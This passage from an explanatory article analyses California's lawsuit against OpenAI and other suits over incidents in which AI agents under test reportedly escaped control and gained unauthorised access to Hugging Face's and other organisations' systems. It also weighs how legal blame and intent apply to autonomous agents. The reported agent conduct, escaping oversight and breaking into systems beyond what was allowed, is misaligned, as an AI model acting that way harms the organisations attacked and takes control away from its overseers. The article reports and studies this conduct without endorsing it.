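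Some newspapers were wary of the vocabulary. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) puts "rogue" in quotation marks, and *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) does the same with "autonomous". The Wall Street Journal's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) uses "rogue" without quotation marks.

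### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. Wells quotes him at a press conference, where he began four sentences in a row with "OpenAI", the last of which was "OpenAI is responsible". He added, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

His lawyers make the same argument in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. They dismiss "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". But they use "autonomous" throughout, and write that OpenAI's models can take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete a task. The word fits their case because autonomy is part of the accusation. If OpenAI knew that its software would act without instructions,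 it had more reason to contain and watch it.

The complaint also uses the company's own warnings against it, as plaintiffs have done with "hallucination". Bonta's lawyers write that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. They allege that it removed safeguards from the models it was testing, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI had told them that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. None of this has been tested in court.

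The lawsuit does not appear to depend on section 1714.46. The title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, and the introduction does not mention AB 316. That is not surprising, because section 1714.46 gives nobody a right to sue. It only bars a defence, so the state would need it only if OpenAI raised that defence.

There is also some doubt about whether the ban would apply. It concerns AI that allegedly caused "harm to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the People of California, not Hugging Face. The state could answer that a public nuisance harms the public by definition. The question hardly arises for the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, because that claim is about the company's own public statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80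 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. A court would have to decide what counts as one violation. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If it counted each person a misleading statement reached, the penalty for a million people would be $5 billion.

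OpenAI has not argued in public that the AI did it. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. No formal answer in court seems to have been reported by early December.

Pusateri's reply resembles Google's remark that hallucinations are a well-known issue for all language models. It has the same weakness, because OpenAI should have expected a problem that every lab has identified.

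Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is general. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over such incidents. The nonprofits repeatedly make AI agents the grammatical subject in their complaint, writing that the agents "escaped" and acted "without human control", but they still blame the five companies and ask the court for orders against them.

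OpenAI may have a better defence than autonomy. In August, before the suit, the legal news service MLex (2026) quoted Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, who thought it a "stretch" to apply consumer protection law to an internal, noncommercial test that did not directly affect consumers. He also doubted that the Hugging Face incident was the best case for testing nuisance law. Bonta's lawyers have partly answered the consumer protection objection by focusing on what OpenAI told its users about safety.

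### Where autonomy could still help a company

AB 316 deals with causing harm, but some laws also require intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, generally requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a company could be liable under it for what an autonomous agent does. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, the company has a real defence based on lack of intent, which is different from arguing that the AI caused the harm. California's statute would not remove this defence, because it cannot change federal law.

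Here the legal meaning of "agent" would work against the company. A corporation can form intentions only through the people who act for it, so courts attribute to it the intentions of employees doing their jobs. If a court treated an AI agent as one of those people, a prosecutor could argue that the program's aim of getting into Hugging Face was OpenAI's aim too. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the opposite view. The title of their essay, which the Assembly committee's staff cite, calls AI systems "risky agents without intentions".

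A prosecutor might not need to prove that much. People at OpenAI intended the agents to hack, but only inside the test. No court appears to have decided whether that intent is enough.
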